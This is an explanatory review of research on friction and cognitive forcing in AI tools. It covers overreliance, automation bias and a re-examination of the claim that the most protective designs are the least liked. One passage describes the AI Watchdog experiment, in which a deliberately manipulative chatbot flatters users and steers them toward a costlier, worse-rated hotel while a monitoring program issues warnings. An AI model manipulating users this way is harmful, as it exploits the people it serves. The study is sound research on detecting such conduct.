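# Why users resist friction in AI-assisted work, and what the friction protects

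## What is friction in AI-assisted work, and how is its rejection measured?

Friction in AI tools is a step, added on purpose, that takes the user time or effort before they can use the AI's output or let the AI act. Designers usually add it to catch the AI's mistakes by making a person stop and look. People often dislike such steps and give them low ratings, complain about them, click through them or switch them off. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported from a meal-planning experiment that the designs that best stopped people from following the AI's wrong suggestions also got the worst ratings. Later studies of such steps still cite this trade-off.

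For *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a worker needs a report on the complaints in 971 words of customer reviews of a productivity app. One click produces a six-step plan and a 521-word draft that follows it. The researchers planted one wrong step in the plan, and the error carries through into the draft. Before the worker can give a final verdict on the draft, the tool asks them to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step, either by selecting an answer from a short list or by typing one. The worker has to look again at a plan they have already read, but thinking about what a step assumes may help them notice that it does not fit the job.

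Some friction causes longer delays. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. This took 3.15 minutes on average with an ordinary chatbot. A version that refused any prompt under 20 words, and kept its replies to about half the length of the prompt, added 3.41 minutes. All six friction designs tested were slower on average than writing without AI. A fixed delay matters more on such short tasks, but users who notice that a tool is slower than working without it have an obvious reason to object.

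### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) sets out four combinations, in which a user accepts or rejects an AI output that is either right or wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, which researchers usually measure as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Rejecting a right output, or needlessly correcting it, is underreliance. Both terms describe behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes overreliance from trust, because someone short of time may accept an answer they do not much trust.

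Overreliance often stems from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount whatever contradicts it, which researchers first described in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters chose the error rate and there was no real AI, so the figures measure how people respond to confident bad advice, not how often hospitals get it.

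*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. A count of accepted outputs picks up errors of commission but can miss errors of omission, because there was no output to accept.

A person who checks an AI's answers can make the results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 cases in 100 right. The person checking it accepts six of the ten wrong answers and corrects three of the other four, but also overrules five of the 90 right answers and gets those cases wrong. The pair scores 88, whereas the AI alone would have scored 90. Checking raises the score only when the person corrects more answers than they spoil, and a good AI gives them far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.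 Where answers are simply right or wrong, overreliance alone cannot make the pair less accurate than the AI, though it can make them less accurate than the person alone if the person is the better judge.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons where experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same team, found a similar shortfall of 0.23 for mostly older kinds of AI, with gains where the person was better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. The experiments vary so much that these averages are not a good guide to a particular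 tool. Still, any kind of friction should be judged by its effect on the quality of the work, because a step that makes people doubt everything would reduce overreliance but could leave the work worse.

### Kinds of friction

Chen and Gero collected 73 friction designs from 24 papers and sorted most of them by whether the tool elicits something from the user, restricts access to the output, or reshapes the output. Sorting designs by what the user has to do gives seven kinds and makes the burden on the user clear.

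- Wait. In the meal-planning experiment, some participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and its suggestion appeared 30 seconds later. A person with nothing to read may form a guess and then notice that the AI's answer differs. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that the benefit runs out: with too little friction people skim, and with too much it is just a burden.
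- Decide first. The user commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. A disagreement then marks the case as one to look at again.
- Request the advice. The suggestion stays hidden until the user clicks for it. Users who settle easy cases alone never meet the AI's errors on them, and those who do ask may read the reply with a question already in mind.
- Answer a question about the output. The question points the user at a part of the work they might have skimmed, such as an unstated assumption.
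- Review a plan. The AI lists the steps it proposes to take. A missing step can be easier to spot in six lines than in a finished draft.
- Approve an action. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, asks permission before it does something such as deleting a file. The user can stop a harmful action before it happens, which matters most when nobody can undo it.
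- Contribute before the AI will write. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a tool, Engage-to-Unlock, that releases more of the AI's writing abilities as the user engages with the task. Someone who has already worked through the material has something to check the AI's text against.

A cognitive forcing function is friction at the moment of decision meant to make a person think before accepting. Examples include making people wait, decide first, request advice or answer a question. An approval prompt is not necessarily a cognitive forcing function, because a person can click to approve without thinking.

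Extra effort does not by itself protect users. Chen and Gero consider friction productive if the added effort goes into the task, the user's own reasoning or the AI's text, but not if it goes into managing the interface. They tried slowing readers down with random capital letters and shaking text, but dropped both because they made the replies hard to read without directing attention to the content.

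### Medical origins

The idea of forcing people to think came to AI from medicine. Pat Croskerry argued in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could learn to interrupt themselves at known danger points. A diagnostic time-out is one such interruption. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* gives the example of a patient whose asthma treatment is not working. The doctor would naturally consider what treatment to add, but during a time-out the doctor asks whether the patient has asthma.

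Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed such habits on a broader scale of forcing functions. The scale runs from removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, so that nobody can give one by mistake, to gentle nudges. The paper also includes checklists and the planned pause in the operating room among workplace strategies against bias.

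The medical evidence is mixed. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reviewed the trials and found that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently helped. But *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports a study in which training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases. Buçinca and colleagues read the literature as favouring a prompt at the moment of decision over teaching people about bias beforehand, and built such prompts into an AI tool.

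Croskerry's doctor chooses to stop and think, but the user of an AI tool faces a step that somebody else added, and can resent it or try to get around it.

### Measuring rejection

Rejection can be stated, in questionnaires and interviews, or behavioural, as when people click through a safeguard, switch it off or leave the tool. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI for ideas, reports a clear case of stated rejection. One participant, who had pasted the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, rejected friction outright. Chen and Gero's logs show behavioural rejection. Two participants met the 20-word minimum without any extra thought, one by padding ordinary requests with long strings of single letters and the other by pasting the chatbot's earlier replies back into the prompt.

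Rating scales measure stated rejection. In the meal-planning experiment, participants rated four statements from 1 to 5, including "I would like to use this system frequently" and "I found this task difficult." Such ratings can show that one design is less popular than another just after use. But the first statement is about the whole system and the second is about the task, so neither isolates the added step. The ratings also cannot show whether people would turn the step off if they could, or how they would feel about it after it had saved them from a serious mistake.

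Researchers usually measure perceived workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they performed. Scores from different studies are not always comparable because some studies omit items. Ghosh and colleagues left out physical demand, and Chen and Gero left out time pressure instead. A high score shows that people found a step demanding, but they may still have welcomed it. In Chen and Gero's study, all six designs raised both perceived workload and people's sense that the writing was their own.

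Researchers use logs to measure users' behaviour. An approval rate is the share of an agent's requests that users allow. A high rate may mean that the agent asks only for sensible things, or that the user has stopped reading because of approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests looking at review time as well. If review time falls while approvals hold steady, or fails to rise when the agent's work gets more complicated, attention is probably slipping. Planted errors are better evidence, since a user who approves one has plainly missed it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff.

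Settings data show who has turned a check off. This is about the most direct behavioural measure of rejection, but it works only where users can turn the check off themselves. A check may stay on because the user is satisfied with it, because they never opened the settings menu, or because their employer locked the option.

The effects of friction are hard to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement with the AI cannot separate people who followed it from people who already thought the same. Two other measures avoid this problem. Switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer. For example, someone who estimates 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. Both measures need a first answer, so the researcher has to make people decide before they see the advice, which is itself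 a kind of friction. Neither measure works well for a long draft that is partly right.

How much users like a form of friction, how much they use it and how much it helps them can differ. Ghosh and colleagues compared the question about assumptions with one that asked what would happen if the most important step in the plan failed or changed. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, yet the people who got it missed planted errors most often, and those who got the assumptions question missed them least often. The finding is shaky because neither group differed significantly from people who got no question, and because the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback overall once the researchers adjusted for the task and for participants' traits. Still, it is enough to show that helpfulness ratings cannot replace a count of errors.

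Friction can also frustrate people while improving their recall. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots refused to give answers and replied only with questions. It raised frustration, and one participant who already knew what to argue wanted supporting facts but kept getting more questions. Yet people later recalled about twice as much of what they wrote with it as of what they wrote with the ordinary chatbot. The better recall shows that people were more involved in the writing, but the study included no planted errors, so it didn't test whether they would have caught a mistake.

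## Where does the claim come from that the most protective designs are liked least?

The claim comes mainly from one online experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who expected the result before they ran it. They knew of research in which students learned more from active classes than from passive ones, yet preferred the passive ones and thought they had learned more from them. Other research had found that visual difficulties in charts improved people's comprehension and recall, although people did not necessarily prefer them. An AI tool that makes people think might therefore help them catch more errors but be less popular.

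Many AI tools show an explanation with each suggestion because their designers hope users will read it and notice bad reasoning. The researchers also theorized that people rely too much on AI because checking every explanation is hard work, so they form a general view of how competent the AI is and act on that. An explanation can increase overreliance, because people may take its presence as a sign of competence. If this is right, better explanations will not help much until something gets people to read them.

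Buçinca and colleagues predicted that when the AI was wrong, people would decide better with cognitive forcing functions than with explanations alone, and that their decisions would therefore be better overall. They also predicted that ratings of the interface would fall as people's decisions improved in cases where the AI was wrong.

### The meal-planning experiment

The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They excluded 49 people who answered more than 55% of the questions by trying to replace an ingredient that was not on the plate. They also excluded 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper omits, leaving 199 participants.

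Each question showed a photo of a meal. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing at random would identify the carbohydrate source about 10% of the time and make both choices correctly about 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the questions. On the others, it failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest, which was a low-carbohydrate food. Given a plate of rice, chicken and carrots, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots. Someone who compared the photo with the AI's list of ingredients could catch this without knowing much about nutrition.

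The experiment compared six designs:

- No AI. Participants saw only the photo and the two lists.
- Explanation. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and its four best replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each.
- Uncertainty. This added a statement of the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure.
- On demand. Participants clicked a button if they wanted the AI's advice.
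- Update. Participants decided first and could then change their answer.
- Wait. The advice came after the 30-second delay.

The last three are the forcing designs. Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different, randomly chosen design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12. Participants rated the system after each block. The session took 15 minutes on average. Participants earned $2.50, and the top performer in each of the three recruitment batches received a $3 bonus.

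### Effects on errors

Forcing helped people when the AI was wrong, but made almost no difference to their accuracy over all the questions.

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant found the carbohydrate source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: participant accepted the AI's wrong source | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant got the whole swap right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
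| All questions: participant found the carbohydrate source | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: participant got the whole swap right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Overreliance on the AI's choice of carbohydrate source fell from 64% to 48%. With either kind of design, about a quarter of the answers were mistakes people made without following the AI. For the whole swap, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

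Even with forcing, people found the carbohydrate source much less often than people who had no AI to mislead them. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so some participants in the update design, who began every question without help, probably found the right ingredient and then gave it up when the AI disagreed.

The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from harder thinking. In the on-demand design, participants who never clicked the button never saw the suggestion, so they could match a bad one only by coincidence, even if they thought no harder.

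The second prediction failed, since forcing brought no overall gain. Forcing may have made people doubt the AI's good suggestions as well as its bad ones. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the published averages imply that, when it was right, participants with explanations found the source about 72% of the time and participants with forcing about 67%. These figures are approximate because the averages come from a statistical model, and the difference between them may be due to chance.

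Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have found the source 75% of the time, well above the average for either kind of design. Overreliance was therefore only part of the problem. Participants with explanations also answered incorrectly on more than a quarter of the questions where the AI was right.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose someone makes 100 such decisions and the AI is wrong on 25 of them. They accept about 16 of the wrong suggestions with explanations (64% of 25) and about 12 with forcing (48%).

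If the forcing design is a 30-second wait, the waits add up to 50 minutes, or 12.5 minutes for each wrong suggestion the person no longer accepts. The time lost may be less, since people can study the photo while they wait. But the experiment took only about 35 seconds per question on average, including instructions and questionnaires, so 30 seconds is a long delay for this task. On-demand advice requires only a click, and deciding first adds however long the first decision takes. The 48% is an average over all three designs, so it is only a rough estimate of the wait's effect.

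The overall score hardly changes. The person with explanations finds the carbohydrate source in about 2 of the 25 cases where the AI is wrong and 54 of the 75 where it is right, for a total of 56. The person with forcing finds it in about 7 and 50, for a total of 57. The 50 minutes of waiting could still be worthwhile if following a bad suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a good one, but it is hard to see why it would be in meal planning.

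The same wait is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were wrong five times in 100 and people still accepted the same shares of its mistakes, forcing would prevent less than one accepted error in those 50 minutes.

### Did people like forcing less?

Buçinca and colleagues state in their abstract that people gave "the least favorable subjective ratings" to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. But the average ratings, in which 5 means strong agreement, do not show a ranking in which the most protective designs came last.

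| Statement | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Forcing did not make the task feel harder. On average, people leaned towards wanting to use the forcing designs, and they liked them much better than working without AI.

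Only the complexity ratings differed significantly between the explanation and forcing designs. Those ratings are hard to interpret, because the interface with no AI was rated the most complex even though it had the fewest parts. Participants may have been rating how hard the whole job felt.

These results fit either a modest dislike of forcing or no dislike at all, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that people liked both kinds of design equally. For trust, the published test implies a plausible range from almost no difference to a drop of about 0.4 points.

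The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in performance or ratings, so the experiment cannot show that the most protective of them was the least popular. It was also too small to rank them with confidence, and could easily have missed a real difference between waiting and deciding first. The researchers analysed 663 decisions in which the AI gave a wrong suggestion. Each block contained three such decisions, so there were 221 blocks with AI help, or about 44 for each of the five AI designs.

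### What the correlations can show

The case for a trade-off rests on correlations between ratings and performance. When the AI was wrong, higher trust and higher preference were associated with worse performance. People who rated the task as more difficult found the carbohydrate source more often. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people did best in the designs they liked and trusted least.

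That conclusion depends on what each point in the correlation represents, which the paper does not state. Participants gave each rating once per block, so each point is most likely one person's rating of a block paired with their score in it. If each point were the average for a whole design, there would be at most six points, too few to support much of a conclusion. The paper also describes an ordinary Pearson correlation, which treats two blocks by the same person as if they came from different people. Its main comparisons of designs do account for blocks that came from the same person.

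If the points are blocks, differences between people could produce the whole pattern. Suppose 100 people all use the same design. Half trust the AI, rate it 4 and accept 70% of its wrong suggestions, while the other half are wary, rate it 3 and accept 40%. Trust and performance would be negatively correlated, but the design could not explain the differences in ratings because everyone used the same one. Randomly assigning people to different designs would not remove this correlation.

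Some of the study's own results suggest differences of this kind. People who found the task harder did better when the AI was wrong, but the contrast between the explanation and forcing designs cannot explain this, because the two had almost identical difficulty ratings. People who liked the system more were worse at finding the carbohydrate source even when the AI was right, which fits the trade-off even less well. A protective step that people dislike should not produce that result, but it could arise if the more capable participants were also harder to please.

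The participants who worked without AI gave the lowest preference ratings and the highest difficulty ratings, and they did best on the questions where the AI would have been wrong. The paper does not specify whether their blocks were included in the correlations for preference and difficulty. If they were, part of the apparent trade-off would reflect people's dislike of working without help rather than dislike of a step added to an AI tool.

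General trust could still explain the pattern, despite one result that seems to count against it. If trusting people simply accept more of what the AI suggests, they should also accept more of its right suggestions, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant correlation there. Agreement with right suggestions is a poor test of how much someone defers to the AI, though, because a wary person who can read the photo will often reach the same answer independently.

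A better analysis would compare each person's ratings and errors between the two blocks. This would control for any fixed tendency to trust AI or to give high ratings. Everyone used two designs, so the experiment collected the data for this comparison, but the published correlations do not include it.

### Need for Cognition

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that forcing might mainly help people who already like to think. After the first block, they used four questions to measure Need for Cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They then split the participants at the middle score.

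When the AI was wrong, people high in Need for Cognition got 2% of whole swaps right with explanations and 11% with forcing. For people low in Need for Cognition, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. The researchers concluded that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. People high in Need for Cognition already did much better at the task, finding the carbohydrate source on 67% of all questions, compared with 44% for the others.

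The gap in benefits is less certain than this suggests. For the carbohydrate source alone, correct answers rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, and both gains were significant. The paper reports a separate test for each group but no test of whether one gained more than the other. A significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ.

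Surprisingly, the people who enjoy thinking, who seemed to gain most from forcing, liked and trusted it less than explanations. Their preference fell from 3.75 with explanations to 3.44 with forcing, and their trust from 3.89 to 3.56. Among people who enjoy thinking less, trust stayed at 3.93 and preference rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.86.

This is the study's best evidence for a trade-off because it directly compares ratings of the two kinds of design rather than relying on the correlations. It is still weak, because none of the differences in the eight comparisons (four ratings in each of two groups) would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

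It is also unclear why people who like to think would resent being made to. They may prefer to choose for themselves when to think hard. Or the low group's ratings may be uninformative, if that group included more people who were rushing through the task for the money. Its members more often chose an ingredient that was neither the right answer nor the AI's suggestion, which could be due to either carelessness or difficulty with the task.

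Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the same forcing design may affect the two groups differently. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people low in Need for Cognition seldom asked for advice available on demand, while people high in it were more than twice as eager to ask. An on-demand design may therefore lead some people to examine the advice and others to ignore it, and those who ignore it miss the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

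Jessica (2022), in the statistics blog post *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, warns of a related problem with research on forcing in general. When the main finding is that a brief interruption improves decisions, it is easy to overlook that people have different reasons for not thinking and react differently to being stopped.

### The authors' limits and proposal

Buçinca and colleagues consider the use of a single, low-stakes task a key limitation. They chose a task about meals because experts such as doctors and judges are expensive and hard to recruit. They were fairly confident that the results would apply more widely, reasoning that experts making critical decisions also take mental shortcuts. That is a reason to expect experts to overrely on AI, but a weaker reason to expect them to dislike forcing, since a doctor responsible for a patient has more reason to accept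 a delay than someone earning a flat fee for 26 questions about food.

The other limitation they give is that forcing made the system seem less usable, so tools with forcing might be less widely adopted because "users will resist using them." The experiment did not test this prediction. Participants could not switch off a forcing step or choose the other design, so the study measured only stated rejection, not whether people would avoid using the tools.

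They proposed using forcing selectively. A tool would predict when forcing was likely to improve the final decision substantially and apply it only in those few cases, taking into account how uncertain the AI was and how much the user enjoyed thinking. They also suggested that people low in Need for Cognition might benefit from stricter steps and still accept them, since that group's ratings had not fallen. The experiment did not test stricter steps.

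In the 100 decisions above, forcing only on the 25 cases where the AI is wrong would cut the waiting from 50 minutes to 12.5 and leave the correct suggestions alone. But a tool that could identify exactly those cases could also correct or withhold the AI's answers. In practice the tool can only estimate which answers are wrong, and its value depends on how often the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

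### How the claim grew

Later writers often state the finding more strongly than the results allow. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that users gave the lowest ratings to the most effective forcing functions. This implies a ranking among the three forcing designs, which the experiment did not find. Ghosh and colleagues write that people often saw the most effective interventions as "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome," but the 2021 questionnaire asked about only one of these, complexity.

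Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the interventions. It then quotes Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist who did not co-author the study, as saying that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. The article thus turns a difference of 0.16 points in how much people wanted to use a system into an account of people abandoning systems.

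Even the original research group changed how it described the trade-off. In 2021 the trade-off was between how acceptable a design was and how well people performed when the AI was wrong. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study of on-demand advice, describes it as a trade-off between effort and enjoyment of the task, although the 2021 questionnaire had no question about enjoyment. When the researchers asked about enjoyment in a new experiment on choosing exercises for fictional people, they found no trade-off between enjoyment and learning. Among people low in Need for Cognition, those who learned more also enjoyed the task more.

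## Has the claim held up in later experiments?

Later experiments only partly support the claim that friction helps people catch the AI's errors, and that people like a design less the more errors it helps them catch. Testing the second part requires at least one kind of friction that works, and ratings from the people who used it. Most later studies lack one or the other. In several, the friction did not reduce errors. In others, researchers recorded people's reactions in detail but did not plant any AI errors for them to catch.

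### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues measured both errors and ratings in their experiment on AI plans. The 214 participants each did five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error: the wrong step in the plan for the app reviews, a missing step in a plan for reorganizing council minutes, and irrelevant steps in a plan for a news summary. One group answered the question about assumptions, another answered the what-if question, a third answered both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed." Participants then wrote feedback to the AI. The researchers counted it as overreliance if a participant accepted a flawed plan or draft in that feedback.

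Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who got no question, so the experiment is evidence that one question works better than another, but not that either works better than no question. Even the difference between the two questions is less certain than it looks, because the test treated the groups' 285 judgements as if they came from 285 different people, when they came from 95 people who each judged three faulty drafts.

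The groups also ended up uneven, although the researchers assigned people in rotation, which should have made them nearly equal. Sixty people finished the study with no question, but only 45 finished with the assumptions question, so about 15 more people must have dropped out of the assumptions group. If the less patient people left, those who stayed would look more careful even if the question had no effect. But it isn't clear that the question drove people away, because 59 finished with both questions, which was more work.

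One of the paper's own analyses gives the opposite result. A mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between tasks, estimates that feedback was accurate 33% of the time in the assumptions group, 42% with both questions, 52% with no question and 58% with the what-if question. Accuracy covers all five tasks, so wrongly finding fault with a good draft counts as inaccurate. The four groups are in exactly the reverse order in the raw results.

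The model also reverses the comparison between tasks. People's raw accuracy was lower on the tasks with planted errors, but the model estimates that it was higher. Statistical adjustment rarely reverses every comparison, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the model as consistent with the raw results. They most likely coded the outcome backwards, which would mean that the 33% is a rate of mistakes and that the model's results favor the assumptions question. But the paper does not mention this, and it would also imply, surprisingly, that people who enjoy thinking were slightly less accurate than others. Until someone checks the data, the model is not good evidence for either side.

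The ratings do not show that people resented the more protective question. Perceived workload did not differ significantly among the four groups. When people rated the mental demand of the added step alone, the assumptions question scored lowest, and significantly lower than the two questions together. People could move on after examining the assumption behind one step of the plan, but on average they examined several. The prospect of a bonus for good feedback may have encouraged them.

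According to the paper's abstract, users found the what-if question more helpful, but the results section shows no significant difference in helpfulness between the what-if and assumptions questions. People who answered both questions rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one did, yet they did not catch significantly more errors. The evidence that people can overrate a step's usefulness therefore comes from the combined design, not from the what-if question.

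In separate interviews, 12 people tried the same tasks with each question and with none. Six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred no question. For everyday tools, ten said they would want one or both questions and two wanted neither. Some complained that the assumptions question was redundant when the AI's reasoning was clear, and one called it "more annoying than helpful." Participants may have been kinder about the designs when talking to a researcher than they would be at work. Still, if the raw results are right, the question with the fewest missed errors was also the least demanding and the most popular, which is the opposite of what the 2021 claim predicts.

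### Deciding first and asking for advice

Two of the three forcing designs from the 2021 experiment have since done poorly in other settings. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could then change it.

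Deciding first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant agreeing with the AI. Overreliance was therefore 48% with friction and 35% without it.

This is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. With 24 people in each group, the published averages are consistent with anything from a very small benefit to a loss of about 27 percentage points. The last block was also unusual, because the researchers had paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong.

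The study shows more clearly how the protection failed. Participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. But once the AI became unreliable, their final answers were worse than their initial ones. Some had evidently abandoned correct answers, as probably happened in the meal-planning experiment. Participants also became less confident in their initial answers, even though these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline before the researchers asked about it directly.

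Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the two groups, although the difference was close to significant. This is weak evidence about whether doctors would accept the step, since someone can trust an AI and still resent having to answer before seeing its advice.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice that people see only if they ask for it. In the first of their three experiments, 80 people judged whether each of 160 pairs of photographs showed the same man. For half of the pairs, the AI's answer appeared alongside the photographs. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, and they did so about a quarter of the time.

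Offering advice on demand did not significantly change overall accuracy. People did slightly worse with it when the AI was right, and this difference was just significant. They did somewhat better when the AI was wrong, but that could have been chance. The AI was right on 148 pairs and wrong on only 12, so the experiment offered few chances to detect a benefit.

Kokje and colleagues found that participants agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its answer than when it appeared automatically, so asking for advice did not make them more critical of it. They probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, where their own opinions were weaker. Giving advice only on request may protect people mainly when they don't ask for it, and offer little protection once they see the AI's answer.

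People can also dislike friction that fails to protect the quality of their work. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* tested a design in which users wrote their own response before seeing the AI's. This step did not make up for the damage the AI's false statements did to the quality of the work, and users found it too much effort. They relied on the AI more when the step was absent. The paper attributes this to people compensating for the earlier effort by relying on the AI once they could. But the same result could mean that writing first reduced reliance while it was required, without improving the work.

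### Does more effort bring more protection?

The claim that protective designs are unpopular is plausible partly because a safeguard that demands more of people seems likely to protect them better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested this assumption by having 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. The chatbot used tactics such as flattery and steered them towards a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. When a second program monitoring the conversation detected manipulation, it displayed a warning with a question for the user to think about. One group could dismiss the warning, while another had to type a reply before continuing.

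People with no protection followed the manipulative advice 71.7% of the time. The warning that people could dismiss reduced this significantly, to 53.7%. With the compulsory reply, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly lower than with no protection. Half of the unprotected participants chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning.

The compulsory reply may still have helped. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly. With 30 people in each group, the true effect of the compulsory reply could be anything from nothing to a reduction of about 18 points. The study also counted unanswered questions as resistance to the chatbot, and people left blank 18% of the final decisions in the two tasks. That could distort the comparison if more people stopped answering in some groups than in others.

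False alarms may explain why the extra effort did not help. The monitoring program caught about nine of the ten planned manipulations per person, but it also raised about four alarms at other points. Someone in the compulsory group therefore had to write roughly 13 replies in a 28-turn conversation. Any text counted as a reply, so people tired of the alarms could type a word and move on.

Two other groups had a briefing on manipulative tactics before they started, and one of them also did a writing exercise about those tactics. Here too, the added effort brought no visible benefit. The group that did the exercise followed the manipulative advice at a rate of 59.3%, compared with 60.0% for the group that had only the briefing.

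The experiment did not measure how much people liked the warnings, but its results suggest a problem with such ratings. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, and 120 of the 150 never flagged any of the planned manipulations. Those who could dismiss the warnings made better decisions than the unprotected group but did not report noticing more manipulation. If people do not realize what a safeguard has prevented, their ratings are likely to reflect its drawbacks more than its benefits.

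Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the AI's explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). Ghosh and colleagues cite the work as evidence that partial explanations reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* reports that they reduce it less than full ones do. These can both be true, since a partial explanation may be better than none but worse than a full one. In that case, a designer who has the full explanation gains nothing by leaving part of it out.

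Forcing can also fail when the AI is biased: *AI Watchdog* cites earlier research in which it did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions.

### Reactions to friction where nobody counted errors

Two small studies provide better evidence on why people object to friction than on whether it protects them. In Chen and Gero's study, each of the 24 participants used all six friction designs, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings across designs. All six raised frustration compared with the ordinary chatbot. The 20-word minimum raised it most, by 7.6 points, and a design that hid the reply again after 15 seconds raised it almost as much. Requiring people to draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied raised it least, by 2.3 points. Several designs were more work than writing the paragraph without AI.

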